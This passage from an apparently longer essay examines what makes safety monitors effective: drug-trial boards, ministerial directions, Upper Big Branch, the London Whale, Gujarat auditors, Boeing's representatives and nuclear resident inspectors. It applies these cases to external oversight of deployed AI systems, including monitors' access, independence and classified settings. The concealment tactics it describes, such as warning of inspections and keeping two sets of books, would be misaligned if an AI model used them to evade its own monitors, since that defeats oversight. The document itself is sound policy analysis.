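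The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial showed why someone has to monitor a trial's results. People who develop extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, assuming that this would save lives. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute funded the trial, which tested three of these drugs and enrolled only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed. Its planners thought harm so unlikely that they first designed a one-sided test, which could detect only benefit. The monitoring board added a matching boundary for harm.

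By the end of March 1989, after an average of ten months, the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, were as follows:

| | Drug (730 patients) | Placebo (725 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |

Patients on the drugs died at about two and a half times the rate of those on placebo. The difference in total deaths was 4.6 percentage points, or about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The standard error was about 1.2 points, so the difference was nearly four times what chance would typically produce. No single doctor could have seen the pattern, because the deaths were spread over many hospitals and deaths among heart patients are not surprising.

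The board recommended stopping both drugs, and the institute did so in April 1989. The third drug, moricizine, continued against placebo because there was not yet enough evidence that it was harmful. That part of the trial ended early, in 1991, after 17 of 665 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on moricizine, compared with 3 of 660 on placebo.

Sponsors can legally reject such advice, but they nearly always take it. No public register counts refusals, so this claim rests on experience in the field, not on a measured rate. Sponsors have fairly clear reasons to comply. A sponsor that wants to argue must first look at the results, which may spoil the trial. If the results have crossed a boundary that the sponsor itself approved, it cannot easily call the committee too cautious. If the trial continues, ethics boards can withdraw their approval, doctors can stop enrolling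 patients, and anyone injured later can challenge the decision in court.

It also helps that a sponsor gains little from continuing to test a drug that kills people. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α is close to 1. The sponsor's and the committee's interests diverge more over how to present good news. The committee monitoring AstraZeneca's American trial of its Covid-19 vaccine had no power over the company's press releases, but it had seen the data. In March 2021, it told US officials that the company might have used outdated data when it announced its results. The officials made this public within a day of the announcement, and the company soon lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79% to 76%.

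### Making the minister sign

British civil servants have a procedure for objecting when a fully informed minister wants to go ahead anyway. The most senior official in a department, the permanent secretary, is normally also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. Spending must be lawful and within budget, proper, good value for money, and feasible. If a plan fails one of these tests, the official raises the problem with the minister. If the minister still wants to proceed, the official asks for a written direction, according to the UK government's *Ministerial Directions*.

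Once the minister issues a direction, the official must carry out the plan, but the minister becomes accountable for it. The papers go to the Treasury and to the government's auditor, who informs the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that questions officials about waste. Since 2011 the government has normally published directions. If one must stay secret, the official sends it to the chairs of two parliamentary committees and explains why, according to Parallel Parliament. The public does not learn how many directions are kept secret.

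Directions used to be rare. Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament, lists between zero and five a year from 1990 to 1999. The government published none from 2011 to 2014. *Ministerial directions shot up amid pandemic, analysis finds* (Civil Service World, 2021) reports 7 in 2018, 5 in 2019 and 19 in 2020. These figures count only the objections that ministers overruled. The Institute for Government (2021) notes that ministers who hear such a warning normally choose another option, and those cases produce no direction.

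In 2015 the Transport Secretary, Patrick McLoughlin, wanted the next operator of rail services in northern England to replace the Pacers, cheap trains from the 1980s. His permanent secretary, Philip Rutnam, advised that this would be poor value for money under the Treasury's rules. McLoughlin directed him to go ahead, arguing that the uncomfortable trains did not fit the government's plans for the northern economy. The Institute for Government's *One direction* argued that ministers give most directions for legitimate reasons. An elected minister may reasonably care about things that a cost-benefit calculation leaves out, and in this case everyone could see who had made the choice and why.

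The procedure works by changing what the minister stands to lose. The commander from the earlier example would lose 1 unit by halting and 2 units in an accident, so she should halt only if the warning is more likely right than wrong. Now suppose she would lose another 18 units if the accident happened after she had signed an override. She should then halt if the warning has more than a 1-in-20 chance of being right, even though the monitor has no new evidence and no higher rank.

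The pandemic showed that this stops working in an emergency. Most of the 2020 directions approved support for businesses, and in June alone the government published six by the business secretary, Alok Sharma. A minister who signs in an emergency can expect people to forgive a mistake, so signing is much less risky. Those decisions may well have been right, but a monitor would face the same problem in a war.

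### What gives advice force

The four institutions differ in what backs their advice:

| Overseer | Criteria agreed beforehand | Information the decision-maker lacks | Publication | Who answers for an override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary Ombudsman | General standards of good administration | Little | Yes | The minister, in Parliament |
| Detention ombudsman | Detention standards, which vary by contract | Much, while case workers were on site | Reports to Congress, often late | Agency heads had to reply within 60 days |
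| Data monitoring committee | Numerical boundaries | Nearly all of it | Usually after the trial or a halt | The sponsor |
| Permanent secretary | Four tests for spending | Little | Normally | The minister, by signature |

A data monitoring committee has the strongest position because two of its advantages reinforce each other. The sponsor agrees to the stopping boundary before knowing whether it will work against the sponsor's interests, and by the time it does, only the committee has seen the results. This would be hard to copy for a deployed AI system, because there is seldom a comparison group, the harms are harder to count than deaths, and the customer often sees more of what the system does than the developer's staff do. The two sides can still agree in advance which logged events would justify a halt.

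Publication puts less pressure on decision-makers than it appears to. It did not persuade a government that was ready to defend its refusal in public, and it may be impossible on a classified network. This limits how much military deployments can borrow from METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

An override can be signed without being made public. Under the British rules for secret directions, a few named legislators still learn who overrode whom. A military customer could send the same letter to legislators or auditors with security clearances. But the letter will deter an officer only if its readers can affect that officer's career and the monitor who asked for it keeps their job.

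## What the monitor is able to see

A monitor who works on site may still depend on the operator for every document he reads and every person he meets. To learn of a danger in time, he needs to get to where the work happens before anyone can tidy it up. He also needs to see the records staff keep for their own use as well as the reports they prepare for him. Staff must be able to answer his questions without risking their jobs, and he needs enough skill and time to understand what he finds. An operator can provide some of these and withhold the rest.

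### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia, run by a subsidiary of Massey Energy. It was the worst American coal mine disaster in 40 years. Inspectors from the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) had the right to enter without notice and to order people out of any area in imminent danger. One inspector was underground that day, about four miles from where the explosion began, and left before it happened.

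MSHA's accident investigators concluded that a coal-cutting machine with worn bits and missing water sprays had probably ignited methane at one end of the coal face. The burning gas then set off coal dust that had built up over days, weeks and months. The company should have covered the dust with enough powdered rock to make it harmless, but had applied far too little. An inspector who saw the mine in its ordinary state could have found most of these problems.

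Managers made sure that inspectors seldom saw the conditions in which miners normally worked. Warning a mine of an inspection is illegal, but dispatchers testified that they had orders to tell the miners underground whenever inspectors arrived, and would face consequences if they did not. The crews could then fix or hide hazards before the inspectors reached them. The company also changed the ventilation in areas where inspectors planned to travel. The mine's head of security told investigators that Massey prohibited advance warnings of inspections, but he had directed guards to give them, and in October 2011 a federal court convicted him of making false statements.

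The written records were no more reliable. Mining companies must keep an examination book, open to inspectors and miners, that lists every hazard they find. At Upper Big Branch, managers also kept production and maintenance books for internal use, and some hazards, such as the removal of water sprays from the cutting machine, appeared only there. Keeping extra books is legal, as MSHA's coal administrator, Kevin Stricklin, explained at a briefing covered in Safety+Health's *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books*, but leaving hazards out of the official one is an offence. In Government Executive's *Mine safety agency offers self-criticism in probe of 2010 disaster* (2011), Stricklin said witness testimony showed that managers knew about the omissions. A former worker at the mine told the Associated Press (2011), "You put in an inspection report what you wanted the inspectors to see."

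An inspector could therefore read the whole examination book and still miss the danger. The accident figures also understated it. When MSHA audited them after the explosion, it found that the mine had had twice as many accidents in 2009 as the company had reported.

That left the miners themselves, but managers told them that raising safety concerns would put their jobs at risk. When one foreman stopped production to fix the ventilation, a witness overheard the subsidiary's president threaten to "get rid of every one of you". MSHA's free telephone line for anonymous complaints received none about conditions underground for about four years.

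When staff are afraid to complain, a year without complaints is very weak evidence that a site is safe. Suppose a monitor thinks a site is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and a safe site has a 95% chance of producing no complaints in a year. If staff at a dangerous site speak freely, it might have only a 20% chance of producing none, so a year without complaints should raise the monitor's confidence that the site is safe from 50% to 83%. If the staff are frightened, that 20% might be 90%, and a year without complaints should raise his confidence only to 51%.

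### What the inspectors missed

Concealment explains only part of the failure. MSHA (2012) also reviewed its own conduct, using a team of employees from outside the district responsible for the mine. In the 18 months before the explosion, inspectors cited 684 violations there. In fiscal year 2009, the mine received more citations and orders under section 104(d), which covers serious failures to comply, than any other mine in the country.

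Inspectors left out parts of the mine on each of their six regular inspections. On the last one before the disaster, they missed areas that the explosion later passed through. They also missed problems that nobody had hidden. The approved plan required two rows of extra roof supports in a passage at the end of the coal face, and the company had installed one. After the requirement took effect in December 2009, inspectors visited that passage four times without citing the company for the missing row. Part of the roof there later fell and restricted the flow of air that should have carried methane away.

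The official books were incomplete, but they contained hundreds of entries from the last four months showing how long known hazards had gone uncorrected. Inspectors made little use of them. In older parts of the mine, they judged the rock dust by eye, as instructed, although studies had shown that this was unreliable.

A monitor who relies on paperwork can lift a halt too early. In September 2009, for example, an inspector used his strongest power and ordered miners out because the company had not trained 40 people to work with the system that monitored the mine's air. He lifted the orders after seeing completed training forms, without asking anyone how the training had gone, so he had no direct evidence that the problem was gone. Investigators later found that the company had not allowed enough time for its annual refresher training on the system or provided the necessary equipment.

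Inexperience was one cause. A trainee needs about two years to become a fully qualified mine inspector, and the lead inspectors at Upper Big Branch had between 13 and 52 months with the agency. Specialists who might have advised them were helping to complete the mandatory inspections instead. The agency had also issued more instructions than an employee could reasonably learn.

The agency had also forgotten a 2004 burst of methane from the mine's floor. Its engineers had investigated the burst and described ways to reduce the danger from another, but the district never required the company to add these measures to its ventilation plan. The two officials who knew about the episode moved to other jobs, and their successors did not find the engineers' reports in the files they used. MSHA believes the methane in 2010 came from the same fault zone. Replacing monitors regularly may keep them from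 growing too close to the operator, but the new monitors need to know what their predecessors learned.

MSHA's reviewers found no evidence that its inspectors' actions had caused the explosion. But an independent panel set up by the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health concluded that timely enforcement would have made the explosion less likely and "possibly could have prevented" it, as Daly (2012) reported in *Investigation exposes role of federal safety agency in West Virginia mine disaster*. The panel is more credible, since MSHA was judging itself. MSHA also had plenty of warning about its own weaknesses. WGBH's *Report mine safety agency could have prevented deadly disaster* (2012) lists five mining disasters between 2001 and 2007 that each led to an internal review and recommendations for change.

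MSHA's reviewers made 100 recommendations this time. In the Department of Labor OIG's *MSHA Is Making Progress to Implement the Upper Big Branch Internal Review* (2013), auditors checked 38 of those that the agency had reported as complete. MSHA had also begun sending teams of experienced inspectors to mines with poor records, partly to make it harder for managers to hide things. By the end of 2011 it had made 387 such visits and found almost 7,700 violations, or about 20 per visit.

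### The London Whale

In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had about 65 bank examiners working on site at JPMorgan Chase when the bank lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers seem likely to repay their debts. The losses came from the Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Its positions were so large that other traders nicknamed one of its London staff the "London Whale". *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) describes the losses, including what the examiners knew and when.

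The OCC's examiners knew little about the portfolio itself. Its net size tripled in the first quarter of 2012, from $51 billion to $157 billion, and the bank did not tell them. Routine reports to the OCC left out the portfolio's results. Some of the Chief Investment Office's regular reports did not arrive, and the examiners did not ask for them until April, after newspapers had written about the trades. Earlier, the bank had temporarily stopped giving the OCC daily profit-and-loss figures for a different division, its investment bank. According to the subcommittee, the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, thought this was too much information to give the regulator.

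The examiners did receive other warnings. JPMorgan limits how much risk each part of its business may take. Between January and April 2012, the Chief Investment Office breached its limits and warning levels more than 330 times, and the bank routinely sent the OCC reports of such breaches. In January the office exceeded its limit on value-at-risk, an estimate of how much it could lose on a bad day, and pushed the whole bank over its limit for four days. The office then adopted a new model, which cut the estimate from $132 million to $66 million. The bank told the OCC about the breach and the new model, but the examiners didn't follow up on either.

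In the examiners' defence, a breach is hard to interpret without knowing what the traders hold, and the bank was withholding that. There were also 330 breaches in four months, nearly three a day, which may have made each one seem less alarming. But an examiner does not need to understand derivatives to ask why an estimate of risk has halved overnight, or why a monthly report is missing. The examiners could have applied a milder version of the launch ranges' rule on lost tracking data by listing the reports they expected and requiring someone senior at the bank to explain any that failed to arrive.

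The bank had far more monitors on site than the mine did, yet they learned about the trades from the press. More examiners would have done little unless somebody had the job of following up on the breaches.

### Whether inspection changes conduct

Upper Big Branch and the London Whale are famous because oversight failed. Disasters that inspectors prevent don't lead to Senate hearings, so a collection of famous cases will make inspection look useless. Comparing inspected workplaces with others is also misleading, because inspectors often go where there has been an accident or a complaint. Even with careful statistical matching, such comparisons can be highly inaccurate, according to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014).

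Researchers could avoid this problem in California because the state's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in dangerous industries for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these businesses with 409 similar ones that the agency had not chosen. It used workers' compensation claims from 1996 to 2006 to measure how injuries changed in each group.

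Random inspections reduced injuries by about 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. A business with 20 injuries a year would have about two fewer. Costs fell by a larger percentage than injuries, so inspections may have prevented some of the worst injuries. The researchers found no effect on sales, jobs, credit ratings or the chance of going out of business.

Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the team had analysed the inspections much as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The Department of Labor's review of the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, was more cautious and rated the evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the agency had drawn its random sample, so they had to build their own comparison group by matching businesses by industry and region. Some of those businesses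 may also have been on the agency's list, and inspectors had some discretion over whom they visited.

These are real weaknesses, but the study's design addresses them fairly well. The two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections. The researchers also counted a business as inspected even if an inspector tried to visit and failed, so uncooperative owners stayed in the results. It is reasonable to conclude that an ordinary inspection that can lead to a fine makes work somewhat safer.

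It is much less clear that this applies to rare disasters. Injuries are common enough for a manager to notice and reduce after one visit. Inspectors cited the Upper Big Branch mine hundreds of times without correcting the combination of faults that killed 29 people. Also, the California study tested visits by outsiders, so it cannot show whether a monitor who stays on site would do better.

### Whether surprise helps

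Politicians and regulators expect unannounced inspections to give a clearer view of risks, as Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013) noted in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections*. The best direct test is *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017), a trial that invited every public hospital in Denmark to take part. Twenty-three agreed, and the trial randomly assigned 12 to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. The visiting teams checked whether each hospital met the national accreditation standards.

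Hospitals appeared to comply equally well whether or not surveys were announced, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary of *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017). But with only 23 hospitals, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If each hospital counts as one observation, a difference would have to be about 1.2 times the standard deviation between hospitals, which is very large, for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The hospitals had also volunteered, so those with the most to hide may have stayed out.

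The main American accreditation body introduced unannounced hospital visits in 2006, and Australia later made short-notice visits compulsory, both without waiting for better evidence. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* points out that the Danish researchers did not study whether surprise visits change a hospital's safety culture, although changing that culture is one of the main reasons for the visits.

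Restaurant inspections in Las Vegas provide another kind of test, because an inspector often checks several kitchens in the same casino or shopping mall during one visit. The first kitchen is surprised, but the others may hear that the inspector is in the building. *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises* (Makofske, 2021) uses this difference to study the effect of a warning. *Inspection regimes and regulatory compliance* (Makofske, 2019) had examined the same question in Los Angeles County. The title of a later paper, *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (2024), refers to two drawbacks of a warning, which are that inspectors detect less and that businesses have less reason to comply the rest of the time.

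*Announced or Surprise Inspections and Oligopoly Competition* (Dechenaux and Andrew, 2019) models competing firms that can either comply or spend money on avoiding detection. In the model, surprise inspections do not always produce more compliance than announced ones.

The evidence would make sense if surprise matters more when an operator can quickly change what the inspector will see. A mine crew can redirect air while the inspector is still on the way, and a cook can throw out old food. A hospital can do much less in a few weeks to change its nurses' training. AI systems are more like the mine, because a customer can change a model's instructions or disconnect it from a tool in seconds. A monitor would learn little about ordinary use from a scheduled demonstration. The customer would find it much harder to prepare logs for a visit if it could not edit them.

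### Secrecy

On a classified network, the law may require the operator to withhold information from the monitor. In the United States, a security clearance makes someone eligible to see classified information, but they must also need the particular information for their work. The most sensitive programmes are compartmented, so only people specifically admitted to a programme may learn about it. The "cleared" researchers OpenAI has promised would therefore be eligible to see classified information, but could still be denied access to any particular piece of it.

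Compartments can hide a pattern from everyone, as the spread of patients over many hospitals did in the heart drug trial. Suppose a military customer uses a model in ten programmes, and a dangerous fault has appeared once in each of four. A researcher given access to three of the ten, chosen at random, has a one-in-three chance of seeing the fault more than once. Half the time he will see it exactly once and may well take it for a fluke.

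Secrecy also stops a monitor from asking for help. In 2003 the White House briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, on a secret surveillance programme, which he was not allowed to discuss with his staff. He wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and, without advice, felt unable to evaluate the programme fully, much less endorse it. He put a copy in a sealed envelope. The public learned of his objection more than two years later, after the press exposed the programme.

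A safety researcher would at least be a technician, but probably not an expert in every way a model can fail. Someone who notices odd behaviour in a model would normally show it to colleagues, try to reproduce it on another copy and ask whether other customers have seen it. On a classified network, even describing the request that caused the behaviour could reveal what the military is doing. The researcher may then have to decide alone whether the behaviour is a harmless error or an early warning, and take that judgement to an officer who has good reason to ask for proof.

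Compartments and bans on consultation can prevent evaluators from doing their analysis. Anthropic's right to redact what METR publishes is a milder restriction, because it applies after the analysis is done.

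## Who employs, pays and rotates the monitor

A monitor who finds a danger may play it down if the operator can replace him, cut his pay or hold back his promotion. His independence depends largely on who selects him, who pays him, who decides on his promotion, and how long he stays in one place. A government or company can change each of these separately.

| Monitor | Who selects | Who pays | Who decides promotion | Length of posting |
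|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The audit firm | At most three years in a row |
| Pollution auditor in Gujarat, experiment | A lottery | A central pool | The audit firm | One year at a time |
| Boeing employee acting for the FAA | Boeing, with FAA approval | Boeing | Boeing | No fixed limit |
| OCC examiner at a large bank | The OCC | The OCC | The OCC | Five years in some cities, under a 2014 plan |
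| NRC resident inspector | The NRC | The NRC | The NRC | Ten years, with exceptions |

The OCC and the NRC both raise most of their money from fees on the companies they regulate, but a bank or power company cannot choose its inspectors or lower their salaries. The source of the money probably matters less than who controls it.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from an experiment on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several rules meant to keep these auditors honest, including that the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports and that no firm could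 audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees ($480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable.

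The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers chose about half of them at random and made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees.
3. They sent independent engineers, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
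4. In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of the other plants, where auditors had not expected a check. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and dust from boilers, they reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the engineers found that only 41% were. At most 41 of every 93 passes, or 44%, could therefore have been correct. The regulator learned almost nothing from a pass, since 41% of all the plants were within the limit anyway.

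The new rules cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. So the improvement did not come from recruiting more honest firms.

Average pollution at the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research centre the economists belong to, puts the fall at 28%. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because several plants under the old rules had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11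 standard deviations.

Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour partly because the regulator could act on them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off electricity or water to about a tenth of the plants. If it had never punished anyone, more honest audits would presumably have achieved much less.

The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so they could not measure each one's effect separately, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when pay began to depend on accuracy. The three-year limit applied throughout and did not keep auditors honest under the old system. If a plant picks the new auditor, rotation just gives it another chance to find a lenient one.

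Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors to plants across the state in 2015. Software now makes the matches, so officials cannot steer a friendly auditor to a favoured plant. AI developers, by contrast, still choose which outside evaluators to admit.

### Factory audits

Large brands pay for audits of working conditions at the factories that supply them, or make the factories pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 such audits, all conducted by one company, at almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

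In a study that compared audits of the same supplier, auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid than when the brand did, and 4% fewer when the team included someone who had audited that factory before. The researchers allowed for the usual drop in violations at later audits as factories fix problems. A returning auditor may grow friendly with the managers, or may focus on the problems found last time and miss new ones.

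These effects are small compared with those in Gujarat. They reduce an average of 6.5 violations to about 5.9 and 6.2. One likely reason is that the brand nearly always decided who would pay, and the auditing company wanted to keep the brand's business whoever paid. In Gujarat the plant was the only customer.

The study is also weaker evidence than the experiment, because nobody repeated the auditors' inspections and a shorter list of violations could sometimes mean a better factory. The researchers found that auditors' skills matter about as much as their independence. Teams reported about one more violation for every seven extra training courses their best-trained member had taken, which is about three times the effect of a returning auditor. Teams with at least one woman reported 6% to 7% more violations than all-male teams. A company that replaced its experienced auditors with untrained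 strangers might well learn less about its factories.

### Boeing's authorised representatives

Boeing is a harder case because its own employees monitor it on the FAA's behalf, as "authorised representatives". More than 1,000 of its employees did this work, according to a 2024 report cited by Aviación al Día (2025). The FAA used to appoint these representatives individually, but by the time Boeing designed the 737 MAX, the company controlled their selection as well as their pay and promotion.

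The MAX had new flight-control software, called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was pointing too steeply up. In 2018 and 2019, a failed sensor set off the software on two flights, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic majority staff, examined what the FAA had known. Boeing had given the agency a great deal of data but never pointed out that MCAS was new. At an internal meeting in 2013, Boeing staff agreed never to discuss it outside the company, according to the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio. Boeing likely wanted to avoid closer FAA scrutiny of the software, CBS News reported, because the agency might then have required pilots to train in simulators, which could have cost Boeing up to $400 million on its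 Southwest Airlines contract alone.

Several of the authorised representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012, and they did not tell the FAA. Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. In 2016 a representative raised concerns within Boeing about MCAS, including that it might activate repeatedly. Business Jet Traveler reported that this person did not pass the concerns on to the FAA and that Boeing did not change the design enough to address them.

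Fear may explain some of this silence. In a 2016 survey at Boeing, 39% of the representatives who replied had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show how often pressure changed a decision, or whether government engineers would have felt less of it. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), so moving the representatives onto the agency's payroll might not have been enough.

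Congress changed the scheme in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. New representatives now need the FAA's approval and have an adviser at the agency, and a manager who interferes with their work can face a fine. In 2022 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorisation for three years instead of the five it had requested, and required that representatives be able to work "free from interference by company management".

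The Act left Boeing in control of its representatives' pay and promotion. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the representatives, which gave managers fewer chances to retaliate against them. But it found that managers could still do so through salaries and through the rankings that decide whom to lay off first. A ban on interference is hard to enforce when the retaliation is a slightly smaller raise, because the employee would have to prove the reason for it.

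Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing's representatives resume issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 jets. The agency had taken over this work for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. It began returning some of the work in September 2025. According to AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*, an eight-month review found that Boeing's checks and the FAA's produced comparable results. The FAA argues that its inspectors can now spend more time watching the aircraft being built.

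This review resembles the repeat readings in Gujarat, and it is better evidence than a promise of independence. But Boeing's staff presumably knew that the FAA was comparing their work with its own. An airworthiness certificate confirms that a finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. MCAS's fault was in the design, so good results on finished aircraft are weak evidence that a representative would now report a flaw like that one.

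### Resident bank examiners

Some bank examiners may defer to a bank even though it cannot dismiss them. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study what it should learn from the financial crisis. His report described examiners who were afraid to contradict their superiors and managers who weakened findings through layers of review, according to an account republished by Common Dreams (2014).

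One supervisor told Beim's team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in." Capture means that a regulator has come to serve the industry it regulates. Examiners relied on friendly relations to get information from the bank, and many believed that a "non-confrontational style" helped, as Bloomberg News reported. They may have been partly right, since people often tell more to someone they like. But examiners also told Beim's team that it was demoralising when a bank complained about them and their superiors didn't seem to support them.

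Beim's evidence came from interviews, and he had no non-resident examiners for comparison. His report shows that some insiders believed capture had occurred, but not how much capture resulted from working in the banks' offices. The layers of review were inside the Federal Reserve and would have weakened a visiting examiner's findings too.

The New York Fed assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her the next year. She said she was dismissed for refusing to soften a finding about how the bank handled conflicts of interest. She had secretly recorded meetings, and ProPublica and NPR argued in 2014 that the recordings showed the New York Fed had still not changed its culture. The New York Fed strongly denied this, CU Times (2014) reported. Judges dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding why she had lost her job. Whoever was right, the New York Fed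 had power over her career and Goldman Sachs did not. Paying monitors independently of the company they examine protects them only if their employer wants to hear what they find.

In 2013 the OCC invited supervisors from Australia, Canada and Singapore, and a former International Monetary Fund official, to review how it oversaw large and midsize banks. They advised it to move resident examiners out of the banks and into its own offices, and to rotate them formally. The agency's *Summary of Responses to Peer Review Recommendations* (2014) describes a plan to move large-bank examiners to another bank every five years in cities that had more than one, in the hope of bringing "fresh perspectives".

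Compliance Week reported that the OCC, which then had about 620 large-bank examiners, planned to keep fewer of them on site and to have its best experts study risks across the whole industry. That could help examiners notice when one bank differs from the others. Bloomberg News later reported that a plan to stop banks from winning over their regulators had ended under President Trump.

Research on bank supervision does not clearly support keeping examiners at a distance. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, studied American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Because both examined the same banks, the economists could compare their toughness directly. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors. The difference seemed to arise because state supervisors worried more about the local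 economy and, to some extent, had fewer resources. The economists found no evidence that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks (the "revolving door" problem).

Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021) studied what happened when a bank regulator closed some of its local offices. The banks those offices had supervised borrowed more, paid out more cash to their owners and became more likely to fail. This suggests that nearby supervisors had been restraining the banks more than protecting them. However, these supervisors were based in local offices rather than inside the banks, so the study is stronger evidence for placing a monitor near the operator than for embedding one within it.

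Revolving doors seem to matter in some jobs. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners grant more patents to law firms that later hire them. Patent examiners make many separate decisions with little publicity, any of which can please a future employer. A bank examiner may impress a future employer more by being tough and knowing the rules well, because banks hire former examiners partly to help them pass inspections. A rule against taking a job with the operator may therefore help, but it could also put off skilled people who expect to work in the industry later. This tradeoff is awkward for AI because many of the people able to judge a model's safety have worked, or want to work, for the companies that build such models.

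### How long a nuclear inspector stays

The NRC has worried since it created its resident inspectors in 1978 that they would grow too friendly with the plants they inspect. It first limited each posting to three years, then raised the limit to five in 1981 and to seven in the late 1990s. In September 2025 the commission raised it to ten because of "continued difficulty in staffing" the posts (Safford 2025, *Staff Requirements*). The NRC can make exceptions to the ten-year limit.

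Rotation removes inspectors who have learned how a plant works. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation*, from 1983, found that resident inspectors generally needed one to two years to feel comfortable at a plant, because reactors and their operating procedures differed so much. Some said it took a couple of years before the isolated faults they had noticed early on began to form patterns that revealed deeper problems. An inspector who takes two years to learn a plant and stays for the full term spends 40% of a five-year posting learning, and 20% of a ten-year one.

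Rotation can also make experienced people quit. When the NRC first moved inspectors from regional offices to plants, it lost 17% of its reactor operations inspectors in a year, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left had been told they would move or had reason to expect it. A replacement needed 18 to 24 months of training. GAO recommended that the NRC encourage inspectors to move but not force them to.

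The problem persisted. Callan (1997) reported in *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* that 22% of resident inspectors had left the programme in a year, double the rate three years earlier. Junior residents had been at their current plants for an average of 1.4 years, and senior residents for 2.1. If everyone had served the full five years, with moves spread evenly over time, the average would have been 2.5. Many inspectors were therefore leaving before they reached the five-year limit, some for promotions elsewhere in the agency. Callan still thought the limit had helped keep inspectors objective, but gave no measurements to support this.

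There is little evidence that long postings make nuclear inspectors biased. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about 20 years without forcing them to move, and told GAO that it had found no case of lost objectivity. In one case the NRC found, the inspector who accepted free show tickets from a power company employee was a visitor from a regional office rather than a resident. But GAO also noted that the NRC had only limited ways of testing objectivity, so it may have missed other cases.

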